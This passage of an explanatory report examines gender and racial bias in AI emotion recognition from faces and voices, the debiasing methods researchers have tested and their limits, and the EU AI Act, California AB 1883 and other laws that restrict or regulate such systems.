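W is the weight of the recording. L(main) and L(biased) are the two models' losses:

L = −Σ y ln p

The sum runs over the emotions, y is the share of annotators who chose an emotion, and p is the model's score for it. (The researchers also gave rare emotions extra weight.) G is a separate loss that trains only the biased model:

G = Σ y × (1 − p^q) ÷ q

Here p is the biased model's score and q is a constant set at 0.7. G gives more influence than the ordinary loss does to recordings that the biased model already scores confidently, which reinforces the patterns that model learned first.

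Suppose most angry recordings come from men. An angry woman's recording might have a loss of 1.6 in the biased model and 0.4 in the main one, so W is 1.6 ÷ (1.6 + 0.4) = 0.8. An angry man's recording might have losses of 0.1 and 0.4, so W is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2. The woman's recording then counts four times as much as the man's.

The method narrowed the gap by only 0.01 on each collection, possibly because the biased model also fails on noisy or badly labelled recordings, which then gain weight too. No method without gender labels brought the gap on MSP-Podcast below 0.18, while reweighting with those labels reduced it to 0.08.

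The skew in these tests was artificial and severe. Lin, Chou and colleagues mention two real speech collections in which men outnumber women by about 2.4 to 1 and more than 9 to 1. A method that works at a ratio of 20 to 1 may have less to correct in ordinary data.

### Altered voices and faces

Developers can also weaken the link between a group and an emotion by adding altered examples to the training data. *CO-VADA* describes a way to do this for voice recordings without gender labels. The developer briefly trains a model, then ranks the recordings of each emotion by how well the model predicts their labels. The better-predicted half probably follows the most common pattern, such as anger in men's voices. Voice-conversion software gives each of these recordings the voice of a speaker from the other half while trying to preserve the emotion, so an angry man's sentence may end up in a woman's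 voice. The developer adds the converted recordings to the originals and trains a new model.

On CREMA-D, again skewed at 20 to 1, the gap in true-positive rate fell from 0.278 to 0.233, and F1 hardly changed (0.651 to 0.653). Converting randomly paired recordings reduced the gap to 0.240, so most of the benefit came from the added variety of voices, not from the ranking. The gap fell least for happiness (0.379 to 0.374) and anger (0.277 to 0.270), and the difference in how often the model labeled men and women angry rose from 0.097 to 0.104.

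In *EMO-Debias*, reweighting with gender labels produced a gap of 0.17 with the same collection, pretrained model and degree of skew. A developer who knows the speakers' gender should therefore probably use that information.

A common technique for face systems is to crop, tilt and mirror the training photographs or increase their contrast. *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Facial Expression Recognition* (Xu, White and colleagues, 2020), an early study of corrections for these systems, tested this technique. On the RAF-DB dataset, the technique raised a network's average accuracy over seven emotions from 65.3% to 72.3% for men and from 63.5% to 74.1% for women.

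Fairness did not improve. Xu and colleagues measured it as

fairness = average accuracy in the worst-served group ÷ average accuracy in the best-served group

so 100% means equal accuracy. Across six combinations of race and gender, fairness fell from 76.7% to 74.8%. Tilting a photograph gives the network another view of the same person, but it does not add anyone from a missing group.

### Hiding group membership

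Xu and colleagues also tried two changes to the network itself. Their attribute-aware network receives the person's race, gender and age along with the photograph, so it can learn how expressions look in each group. Their disentangled network is trained to keep that information out of its features. Extra branches try to predict race, gender and age from the features, and a penalty pushes these predictions towards equal probabilities, such as one third for each of three racial groups.

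The table gives average accuracy on RAF-DB, with cropped and tilted photographs added in training.

| Group | Plain network | Attribute-aware | Disentangled |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 73.3% | 73.9% | 74.5% |
| Black men | 66.4% | 80.2% | 78.7% |
| Asian men | 67.8% | 68.4% | 70.2% |
| White women | 74.7% | 74.9% | 75.5% |
| Black women | 87.6% | 75.8% | 74.6% |
| Asian women | 65.6% | 68.4% | 69.0% |
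| Fairness | 74.8% | 85.3% | 87.7% |

The disentangled network has the highest fairness score, but most of its gain comes from a drop in the highest accuracy for any group. That figure fell by 8.9 points, while accuracy for Asian women, the worst-served group, rose by 3.4. If the highest accuracy had stayed at 87.6%, the fairness score would have reached only 78.8%.

The results for Black people are also unstable. The test set contains only five fearful Black faces, and fear counts for a seventh of the average, so one of those faces can change the average for Black people by almost 3 points. Correcting for several attributes at once can improve fairness on one and reduce it on another. The attribute-aware network scored 71.6% for fairness by age, compared with 75.8% for the plain one.

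On the much larger CelebA collection, where the task was only to detect a smile, all three networks were about 93% accurate and scored about 96% for fairness across gender and age. Neither correction made a noticeable difference. *Balancing the Scales* (2024) later used a method that aligns the network's internal representations, and reported better accuracy and less bias on RAF-DB than Xu and colleagues had.

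Adversarial training applies a similar idea to voices. An emotion model competes with a second model, the adversary, which tries to guess the speaker's gender from the emotion model's features. The emotion model minimises

objective = L − λ × A

A = −[g ln h + (1 − g) ln(1 − h)]

L is the loss for emotion, as before, and A is the adversary's loss. The label g is 1 for one gender and 0 for the other, and h is the adversary's estimate of the probability that g is 1. The constant λ sets how much hiding gender matters compared with recognising emotion. Lin, Chou and colleagues set it at 3.2.

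The adversary learns to make A small, while the emotion model learns to make it large. If the adversary assigns a probability of 0.9 to the right gender, A is 0.105. If it can only guess, with a probability of 0.5, A rises to 0.693, which lowers the emotion model's objective by 3.2 × 0.588, or 1.88.

On MSP-Podcast, adversarial training reduced the demographic parity gap, which reflects how often each gender receives each emotion label, from 0.12 to 0.03. But the gap between genders in true-positive rate rose from 0.19 to 0.52. Both can happen because a model can label equal shares of men and women angry while being wrong more often about which women are angry.

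Earlier studies had found that adversarial training worked when each recording had a single emotion label. Lin, Chou and colleagues used recordings that could have several, and they suggest that removing gender information disrupted what the model had learned about emotions that occur together. That information may also have been useful in itself, because it is harder to tell a naturally high voice from a raised one without knowing whether the speaker is a man or a woman.

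### Equal error rates on biased labels

All these studies count errors against labels from annotators. If the labels are biased, a correction that equalises error rates can preserve the bias.

Suppose 200 men and 200 women lower their brows in the same way. Annotators label 120 of the men angry but only 60 of the women. In each group, a corrected system finds 80% of the faces labelled angry and wrongly calls 10% of the others angry.

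| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled angry | 120 | 60 |
| Labelled angry and called angry | 96 | 48 |
| Labelled not angry | 80 | 140 |
| Labelled not angry but called angry | 8 | 14 |
| All faces called angry | 104 (52%) | 62 (31%) |

The system satisfies equalised odds, yet it calls 52% of the men and 31% of the women angry for the same expression. In general,

gap in verdicts = (true-positive rate − false-positive rate) × gap in labels

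which here is (0.8 − 0.1) × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.21. Making the system more accurate makes this worse, because a system that matched every label would reproduce the full gap of 30 points.

### Using action units as a reference

Chen and Joo found this kind of bias by comparing men and women with the same action units, and they also built a correction for it. They had already shown that changing the labels removed most of the gap in a trained model. But they consider changing labels undesirable and warn that it may have legal implications, because the developer would be training on falsified data.

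Their alternative leaves the labels alone and adds a penalty. The program takes photographs in threes: a first face, a second with the same action units and a third with different ones. The network represents each face as a list of numbers, and

penalty = max(0, d(same) − d(different) + m)

where d(same) is the squared distance from the first face to the second, d(different) is the squared distance from the first to the third, and m is a minimum margin. The full objective is

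objective = ordinary loss + λ × sum of the penalties

A larger λ lets the network depart further from the annotators' labels. If d(same) is 0.9, d(different) is 0.5 and m is 0.2, the penalty is 0.9 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6. Training can reduce it by moving the representations of a man and a woman with the same smile closer together, even if annotators labeled only the woman happy.

Chen and Joo trained networks on 20,000 photographs from ExpW and tested them on laboratory photographs in which equal shares of men and women were happy. The uncorrected network labeled women happy more often than men, by an average of 5.9 percentage points, and the corrective penalty reduced this gap to 0.6 points. Four existing methods, designed mainly for skewed collections of images, left gaps of 2.9 to 7.6 points. With a smaller network and 8,000 photographs, the penalty reduced the gap from 7.9 points to 2.8.

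Each average comes from only five training runs, and the results varied, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points for the corrected network in the first test. The comparison also reports gaps but not accuracy, so it does not show whether the correction makes the network less accurate.

Chen and Joo's method is only as fair as the software that detects the action units. The program they used, OpenFace, was about equally accurate on men's and women's smiles. But Pahl and colleagues found that another detector was much less accurate on older faces, so using it to correct for age could add a new bias. Voice developers have no reference comparable to action units, because pitch and loudness differ between speakers even when their mood is the same.

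### Whether a correction works on new data

A company that buys a corrected model will use it on people who were not in the developer's dataset. *Is It Still Fair?* tested gender fairness in that situation. The researchers adapted a model from English podcasts to Taiwanese Mandarin podcasts, then added a reweighting method that corrected only for bias in the English data. The table shows the gap between men and women in how often the model assigned each emotion, where 0 means no difference.

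| Emotion | English, before | English, after | Mandarin, before | Mandarin, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.352 | 0.121 | 0.541 | 0.320 |
| Happiness | 0.375 | 0.135 | 0.540 | 0.411 |
| Anger | 0.380 | 0.159 | 0.534 | 0.321 |
| Sadness | 0.356 | 0.277 | 0.567 | 0.404 |

The study's figures show a partial improvement in Mandarin, although the study concludes that the correction did not carry over. For anger, the gap fell by 58% in English and 40% in Mandarin, where it remained twice as large as in English.

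Some of the improvement in Mandarin may have come from the model getting worse, since a model that is close to guessing is less able to treat men and women differently. Its average recall on the anger task, where guessing would score 50%, fell from 58.0% to 49.9% for men and from 71.8% to 58.4% for women.

A correction fitted to the bias in one dataset can fail on another. Suppose a model scores women's happiness 0.10 too high in English, and training removes that error by lowering their scores. If the model would have scored women 0.25 too high in Mandarin, their scores will still be 0.15 too high after the correction. If it would have scored them 0.05 too low, the correction will make their scores 0.15 too low. The bias could differ between the datasets because Mandarin uses pitch to distinguish words, because men and women show different emotions in the two datasets, or because the annotators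 have different expectations.

The researchers then trained a model to hide gender in both languages at once, while keeping its representation of each gender similar across the two. The gap for anger in Mandarin was 0.260, compared with 0.363 for reweighting in the same set of results. The first set gave 0.321 for reweighting, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Overall recall in Mandarin was 1.2 to 2.5 points lower than without fairness correction, depending on the emotion.

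This method requires gender labels for the Mandarin speakers during training, but not when the model is in use. A call centre that wanted the same benefit would need recordings of its own callers, labelled by gender. Without them, it could not even check whether the vendor's correction still worked.

### A separate threshold for each group

A customer who cannot retrain a model can still change the threshold. In the earlier example, group B's anger scores are 0.3 standard deviations too high, so a threshold that flags 5% of group A flags 8.9% of group B. If the customer raises the threshold for B by 0.3 standard deviations, the system flags 5% of each group.

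Setting a separate cut-off score for each demographic group can be illegal in hiring. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits employers from adjusting scores or using different cut-offs on employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An interview score that decides who gets a job would probably count as such a test. The provision does not mention age or disability, and it covers only hiring and promotion, so it would not apply to a shop's security cameras. It is less clear how it applies to corrections made during training, because these change the model for everyone instead of setting a different cut-off for each group.

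Separate thresholds also require the customer to know which group each person belongs to. An employer may have asked its staff, but a shop or call centre usually has not asked the people it serves. Software could guess, but a wrong guess could lead to the wrong threshold. In the test by Kamruzzaman and colleagues, multimodal models identified race correctly for 77% of faces. If software assigned 77% of people to the right group in this example, and its mistakes were unrelated to the anger scores, the customer would flag about 4.5% of group A and 5.9% of group B, leaving more than a third of the original gap.

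People the software misclassified would bear most of that error. A member of group B mistaken for a member of A would still face an 8.9% chance of being flagged. Some people belong to more than one racial group or to neither of the two genders on the system's list, so no threshold would clearly apply to them. The attribute-aware network that Xu and colleagues tested has the same practical problem, because it needs each person's race, gender and age every time it scores a face.

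### Withdrawing the product

A company can also stop selling emotion scores. In June 2022 Microsoft announced that its Azure Face service would no longer infer emotional states or attributes such as gender, age, smile and makeup. It closed these features to new customers on June 21 and gave existing customers until June 30, 2023, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*.

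Microsoft (2022) gave three main reasons for ending general access to its tool for inferring emotion from faces: scientists did not agree on a definition of "emotions", inferences from faces did not generalise well across uses, regions and demographic groups, and the technology raised privacy concerns. It also warned customers that such features could expose people to stereotyping, discrimination or unfair denial of services. Better training data might have reduced the differences between groups, but it would not have settled what the scores meant.

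Microsoft kept the parts of the service that locate a face, report its head angle and landmarks, and detect whether the image is blurred. It also kept using emotion recognition in its Seeing AI app. Customers who wanted to identify people by their faces now had to apply for access.

Microsoft found that some apparent unfairness in its face service came from dark or blurred images, which can be more common in some demographic groups. It introduced a tool that flags poor lighting, blur and awkward head angles in photographs used to verify identity. An emotion service could use a similar check to ask for a better photograph before giving a score. If it refused to score poor images instead, the affected groups would receive fewer results.

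Emotional AI's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* points out that the withdrawal applied only to Azure Face, which made it narrower than some headlines implied. Microsoft promised only to "carefully analyze" other systems that infer emotions, including those that do not use faces.

Other companies continued to sell the technology. Google Cloud still documents emotion ratings for faces, and Hume AI's *Expression Measurement* describes a service for scoring faces and voices and suggests using it to monitor live calls. Amazon's Rekognition still returns emotion scores, although AWS now forbids customers to use them in ways that violate the European Union's AI Act.

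## Laws on emotion recognition

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, bans most emotion recognition at work and in education and regulates it elsewhere. California passed its own ban for employers in 2026. What each law covers depends on how it defines the technology, and a product outside the definition can still make more errors for some groups.

### What the AI Act counts as emotion recognition

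SpringLex's *Article 50 Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* reproduces the EU AI Act's definition of an emotion recognition system. It is an AI system whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, such as facial expressions, voice, gait and typing rhythm. EU data protection law treats such data as biometric only if they can identify someone, but the AI Act drops that condition. A company therefore can't avoid the Act by showing that its software does not identify the people whose voices it scores.

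The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret "emotion" broadly in the definition of emotion recognition. Under this reading, emotion includes attitudes, so a system that reports an "angry attitude" instead of anger is still covered. Physical states such as pain and fatigue are outside the definition. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

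The legal definition of emotion recognition excludes detecting visible expressions, unless they are used to infer an emotion. A broadcaster may count how often its newsreaders smile, and a program may report raised lip corners, but software that concludes from either that a person is happy is emotion recognition. A biased product can therefore fall outside these rules. For example, they would not cover a smile detector that misses more men's smiles than women's.

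Software that infers mood from written text is also outside the definition, because text is not biometric data. A vendor that stops analysing applicants' voices and scores only the transcripts may therefore avoid the rules on emotion recognition, even if its text model misreads some dialects.

### The ban at work and in education

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans the sale and use of AI systems for inferring emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal did not include this ban, as Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* points out.

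Recital 44, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, gives the reasons for the ban. It lists "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability" as key shortcomings. Barrett and colleagues applied the same three criteria in their review of facial expressions, which the Commission's guidelines cite. The recital also warns of discriminatory outcomes. To explain why the ban covers only work and education, it cites a separate concern, the imbalance of power between employers and workers and between schools and students.

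The Commission interprets "workplace" to include job applicants, contractors, trainees and volunteers. An employer in the EU could therefore no longer score applicants' emotions from their faces in a video interview. The table shows how the guidelines apply to less obvious cases.

| Use | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| A call centre tracks its agents' anger | Yes |
| A call centre tracks its callers' anger | No |
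| Agents practise with emotion software, and the results cannot affect their jobs | No |
| A shop's cameras look for customers about to commit a robbery | No, if the shop does not track staff and has sufficient safeguards |
| A university infers whether students are interested | Yes |
| A university tracks eye movements in an online exam to detect cheating | No, unless it also infers emotions |
| A language-learning app reads its users' emotions | Only if a school requires students to use it |
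| An employer looks for signs of burnout or depression | Yes |
| Software helps an autistic employee understand colleagues' emotions | No, under the medical exception |
| An employer measures the stress of people working with dangerous chemicals | No, if stress creates a specific danger |

The Commission reads the medical and safety exceptions narrowly. Therapeutic uses require a certified medical device, and general monitoring of wellbeing doesn't qualify. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, so an employer cannot use it to justify emotion recognition for preventing theft or fraud. Even when the exception applies, the employer must first consider less intrusive methods and may not reuse the data to judge performance.

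An employer could also use a general-purpose multimodal model to rate its staff's moods from video. The ban would probably apply to the employer even if the developer never advertised the model for that purpose, because Article 5 covers the use of a system as well as its sale.

### Rules for other uses

The Act classes emotion recognition outside work and education as high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems must check their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take steps to prevent and correct them. They must also document the system and assess whether it meets the Act's requirements. The Act doesn't limit how much error rates can differ between groups, so a developer could comply and still sell a system that makes more errors for one group.

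These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Because technical standards and national arrangements were late, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them but left the ban unchanged.

| Rule | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Ban at work and in education | 2 February 2025 | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to inform people | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
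| High-risk rules for emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |

Systems already on the market before December 2027 come under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly. A shop could therefore keep using an old emotion camera indefinitely, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption may also discourage vendors from reducing bias in old systems, since a redesign might bring those systems under the rules.

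The Omnibus partly addresses the shortage of demographic records. It lets developers and users of AI systems process sensitive data, such as data on race or health, when they cannot otherwise detect or correct bias. They must protect the data, delete them afterwards, and give no other party access. This last condition protects the people recorded, but it also prevents companies from sharing the records with an independent auditor. The rule does not require developers or users to test for bias.

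Public bodies that enforce discrimination law can now also obtain documents about an AI system through the system's supervisory authority, which can request them from the developer or the customer. An equality body could use this power to ask for error rates that a rejected applicant would never see, if anyone has calculated them.

The EU AI Act also requires anyone who uses an emotion recognition system to tell the people exposed to it that it is in use. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that this duty covers recordings analysed later as well as live monitoring, and that breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. But the notice does not have to state the system's purpose, so a shopper might learn that a camera reads emotions without learning that guards receive the scores. The duty does not apply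 to systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crime.

### Has anyone enforced the ban?

Authorities had little power to enforce the ban during its first 18 months. The Act's chapter on penalties applied from 2 August 2025, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. But the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* noted in May 2026 that the rules for enforcing the bans would not apply until 2 August 2026, and that member states were still choosing their authorities. The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to Compliance Kit's *Prohibited AI Practice (Article 5 EU AI Act)*.

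In September 2026, Denmark's digital agency announced that it had completed its first checks on banned AI practices, in telemarketing among other industries (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026)). Telemarketing companies could use software to score their agents' voices. However, the agency also enforces bans on manipulation, social scoring and other practices (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*), so these checks are not evidence that it investigated emotion recognition.

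The first test of the Commission's own enforcement concerned incidents at AI laboratories, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October. No authority seems to have announced a fine for breaking the ban on emotion recognition, but enforcement began too recently for this to show that employers are complying.

### California's AB 1883

California governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1883 on 30 September 2026. It forbids employers to use AI surveillance tools to recognise, infer or predict employees' emotional states, or to collect data from their nervous systems. It covers private companies and public bodies, including cities and state universities. The act gives no start date, but it would probably take effect on 1 January 2027, because California laws generally take effect on 1 January of the following year (*California Closes Legislative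 Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*).

Earlier versions of the bill would also have restricted drawing conclusions about workers from their gait and using facial recognition to discipline them. The legislature removed both provisions and narrowed the group of people protected. A version analysed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection included independent contractors, but the final act protects "employees" and doesn't mention contractors or job applicants. It would probably not help an applicant like Brendan Baker, who sued CVS over a HireVue interview.

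In another respect, AB 1883 is broader than the European ban, because it isn't limited to biometric data. An employer that uses AI to infer employees' moods from their emails would be outside the EU ban but would probably break the California law.

The act exempts some work on aircraft, defence and space, where an employer reasonably needs a surveillance tool to comply with a federal law, regulation or contract. Its safety clause is harder to interpret. An employer may use a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. This could mean that an employer may infer emotions whenever the purpose is safety, which could let it score everyone's anger in the name of preventing violence. Barnes & Thornburg's *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance* interprets the clause to mean that even safety tools may not use emotion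 recognition. But tools that don't infer emotions are legal anyway, so this interpretation makes the words about safety redundant. A court will probably have to decide which interpretation is correct.

California's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can enforce the act, which carries a penalty of up to $500 per violation. They can also ask a court to stop the practice and award punitive damages. The legislature removed a provision that explicitly let employees sue, but one clause of the final text still refers to an employee recovering the penalty.

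### Discrimination, privacy and audit laws

Other laws can apply to emotion scores without banning them. The table compares the European ban with one American example of each approach.

| Approach | Example | What someone must show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | AI Act, Article 5(1)(f) | An employer or school uses AI to infer emotions from biometric data | Biased tools outside the definition |
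| Discrimination law | Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 | A practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage | Scores that are equally wrong for everyone |
| Biometric privacy law | Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act | A company collected a face scan or voiceprint without written consent | Biased scoring of people who consented |
| Audit law | New York City's Local Law 144 | An employer did not commission an audit or give notice | Unequal results that an audit has disclosed |

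Under Title VII, an employer can be liable for a practice that disproportionately harms workers of one race or sex, even without intending to discriminate. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. Title VII also covers tools that the European definition of emotion recognition leaves out, such as smile counters and transcript scores. A court can order the employer to hand over other workers' scores, but someone first has to suspect bias and bring a case, usually without access to those scores.

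The Illinois act is easier to use because a person does not have to prove that a score was wrong. A company must explain in writing what it is collecting and why, and obtain written consent. People can sue for $1,000 if the company negligently fails to do so. The act covers scans of face geometry, which could include the landmarks that many emotion systems use. Software that measures tone without creating a voiceprint may fall outside it. Consent does not reduce errors, and a worker who needs the job may not feel free to refuse.

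New York City's law requires a yearly audit that compares a tool's results by sex, race and ethnicity, but an employer may keep using a tool that performs badly. The audit does not have to cover age, so it could miss lower accuracy on older faces.

### A call worker's tone and a driver's fatigue

EU law prohibits an employer from using software to rate how warm or angry its call-centre agents sound and including the ratings in their performance reviews. The employer may still measure how loudly an agent speaks, as long as nobody treats loudness as a sign of anger. It may also rate callers' emotions if it tells them. The EU's rules for high-risk AI will apply to systems that rate callers' emotions from December 2027, except for older systems that have not been changed.

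Scoring callers' emotions can still harm agents. If an employer ranks agents by how many of their callers sound angry, and the software too often labels callers with one accent as angry, agents who serve more of those callers will rank lower. The Commission's guidelines allow a call centre to track callers' emotions, for example to help staff cope with angry customers, but contain no example of an employer using those scores to judge staff.

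In California, rating the agents will be illegal once AB 1883 takes effect. The penalty depends on what counts as a violation, which the act does not define. For a centre with 300 agents, one violation per agent would mean a penalty of up to $150,000, which might not deter a large company. If each agent takes 700 calls a month and every scored call is a violation, the maximum would be $105 million a month.

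A delivery company might install a camera that watches for drooping eyelids and sounds an alarm when a driver seems tired. The AI Act does not treat this as emotion recognition, because fatigue is a physical state, so the ban and the duty to inform people about emotion recognition do not apply. AB 1883 does not define "emotional state", but fatigue probably isn't one, and the safety clause supports that reading.

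This exemption does not require the camera to work equally well for everyone. It could fail to find a dark-skinned driver's face at night, or mistake naturally low eyelids for sleepiness. False alarms do little harm on their own, but they do more if they end up in a driver's disciplinary record. If the company used these records to evaluate drivers, the system could come under the AI Act's separate high-risk category for managing workers.

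If the company also used the same camera to detect anger in drivers, it would be inferring emotions at work. It would then need the safety exception, and would have to show that detecting anger was strictly necessary to protect life or health. It could not use the anger scores in performance reviews.

### Should governments ban it?

Supporters of a ban argue that AI cannot reliably infer emotions. Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, gives this reason in *Forbudt brug af AI* and adds that using AI for this purpose at work or in education can lead to surveillance and discrimination. If a scowl is weak evidence of anger, equalising error rates across groups still leaves many people with false scores. Laws that target only differences between groups would allow a system that is equally unreliable for every group.

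A ban is also easier to enforce than a rule against biased scores. Proving bias may take recordings from hundreds of people in each group, but an investigator enforcing a ban mainly has to establish what the vendor claims the software infers, which may be written in a contract or on a product page. Vendors can rename their scores, and disputes over words such as "engagement" or "empathy" are likely, but these are much easier to settle than disputes over what thousands of people felt.

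Opponents point to uses that help people, such as software that describes facial expressions to a blind employee. The European exceptions allow this, but leave it somewhat unclear which accessibility tools need certification as medical devices. AB 1883 has no medical or accessibility exception. It probably doesn't prevent an employee from choosing to use such a tool, because it restricts employers, but an employer might hesitate to supply software that analyses other employees' faces. An explicit exception would solve this problem without permitting emotion scores in performance reviews.

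Emotion recognition might improve, especially if it combined faces and voices with information about the situation. The AI Act makes any improvement harder to establish at work. Its rules for testing high-risk systems in real conditions do not override its ban on emotion recognition in the workplace, so an employer in the EU could not run the long comparison between software and human reviewers that would show which is fairer. Researchers can still test the technology on volunteers outside the workplace. The Commission must review the list of bans every year, but lifting one would require new legislation. The limit on workplace testing is a real drawback, though it is reasonable to expect developers to produce evidence before they sell a tool for judging workers.

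A ban also leaves the judgement to managers, who have their own biases. This objection would be stronger if vendors had shown that their products reduce unequal errors.

Others think the European ban is too narrow, because inferring emotion is no sounder at a border than in a job interview, and a false score at a border could lead to a search. In a 2025 consultation that drew 547 responses, several respondents asked the European Commission to ban emotion recognition in sensitive areas such as migration. The Commission replied in its 2026 report that it saw no immediate need, because it lacked empirical evidence that the high-risk rules were insufficient. Those rules had not yet started to apply, so nobody could have supplied that evidence.
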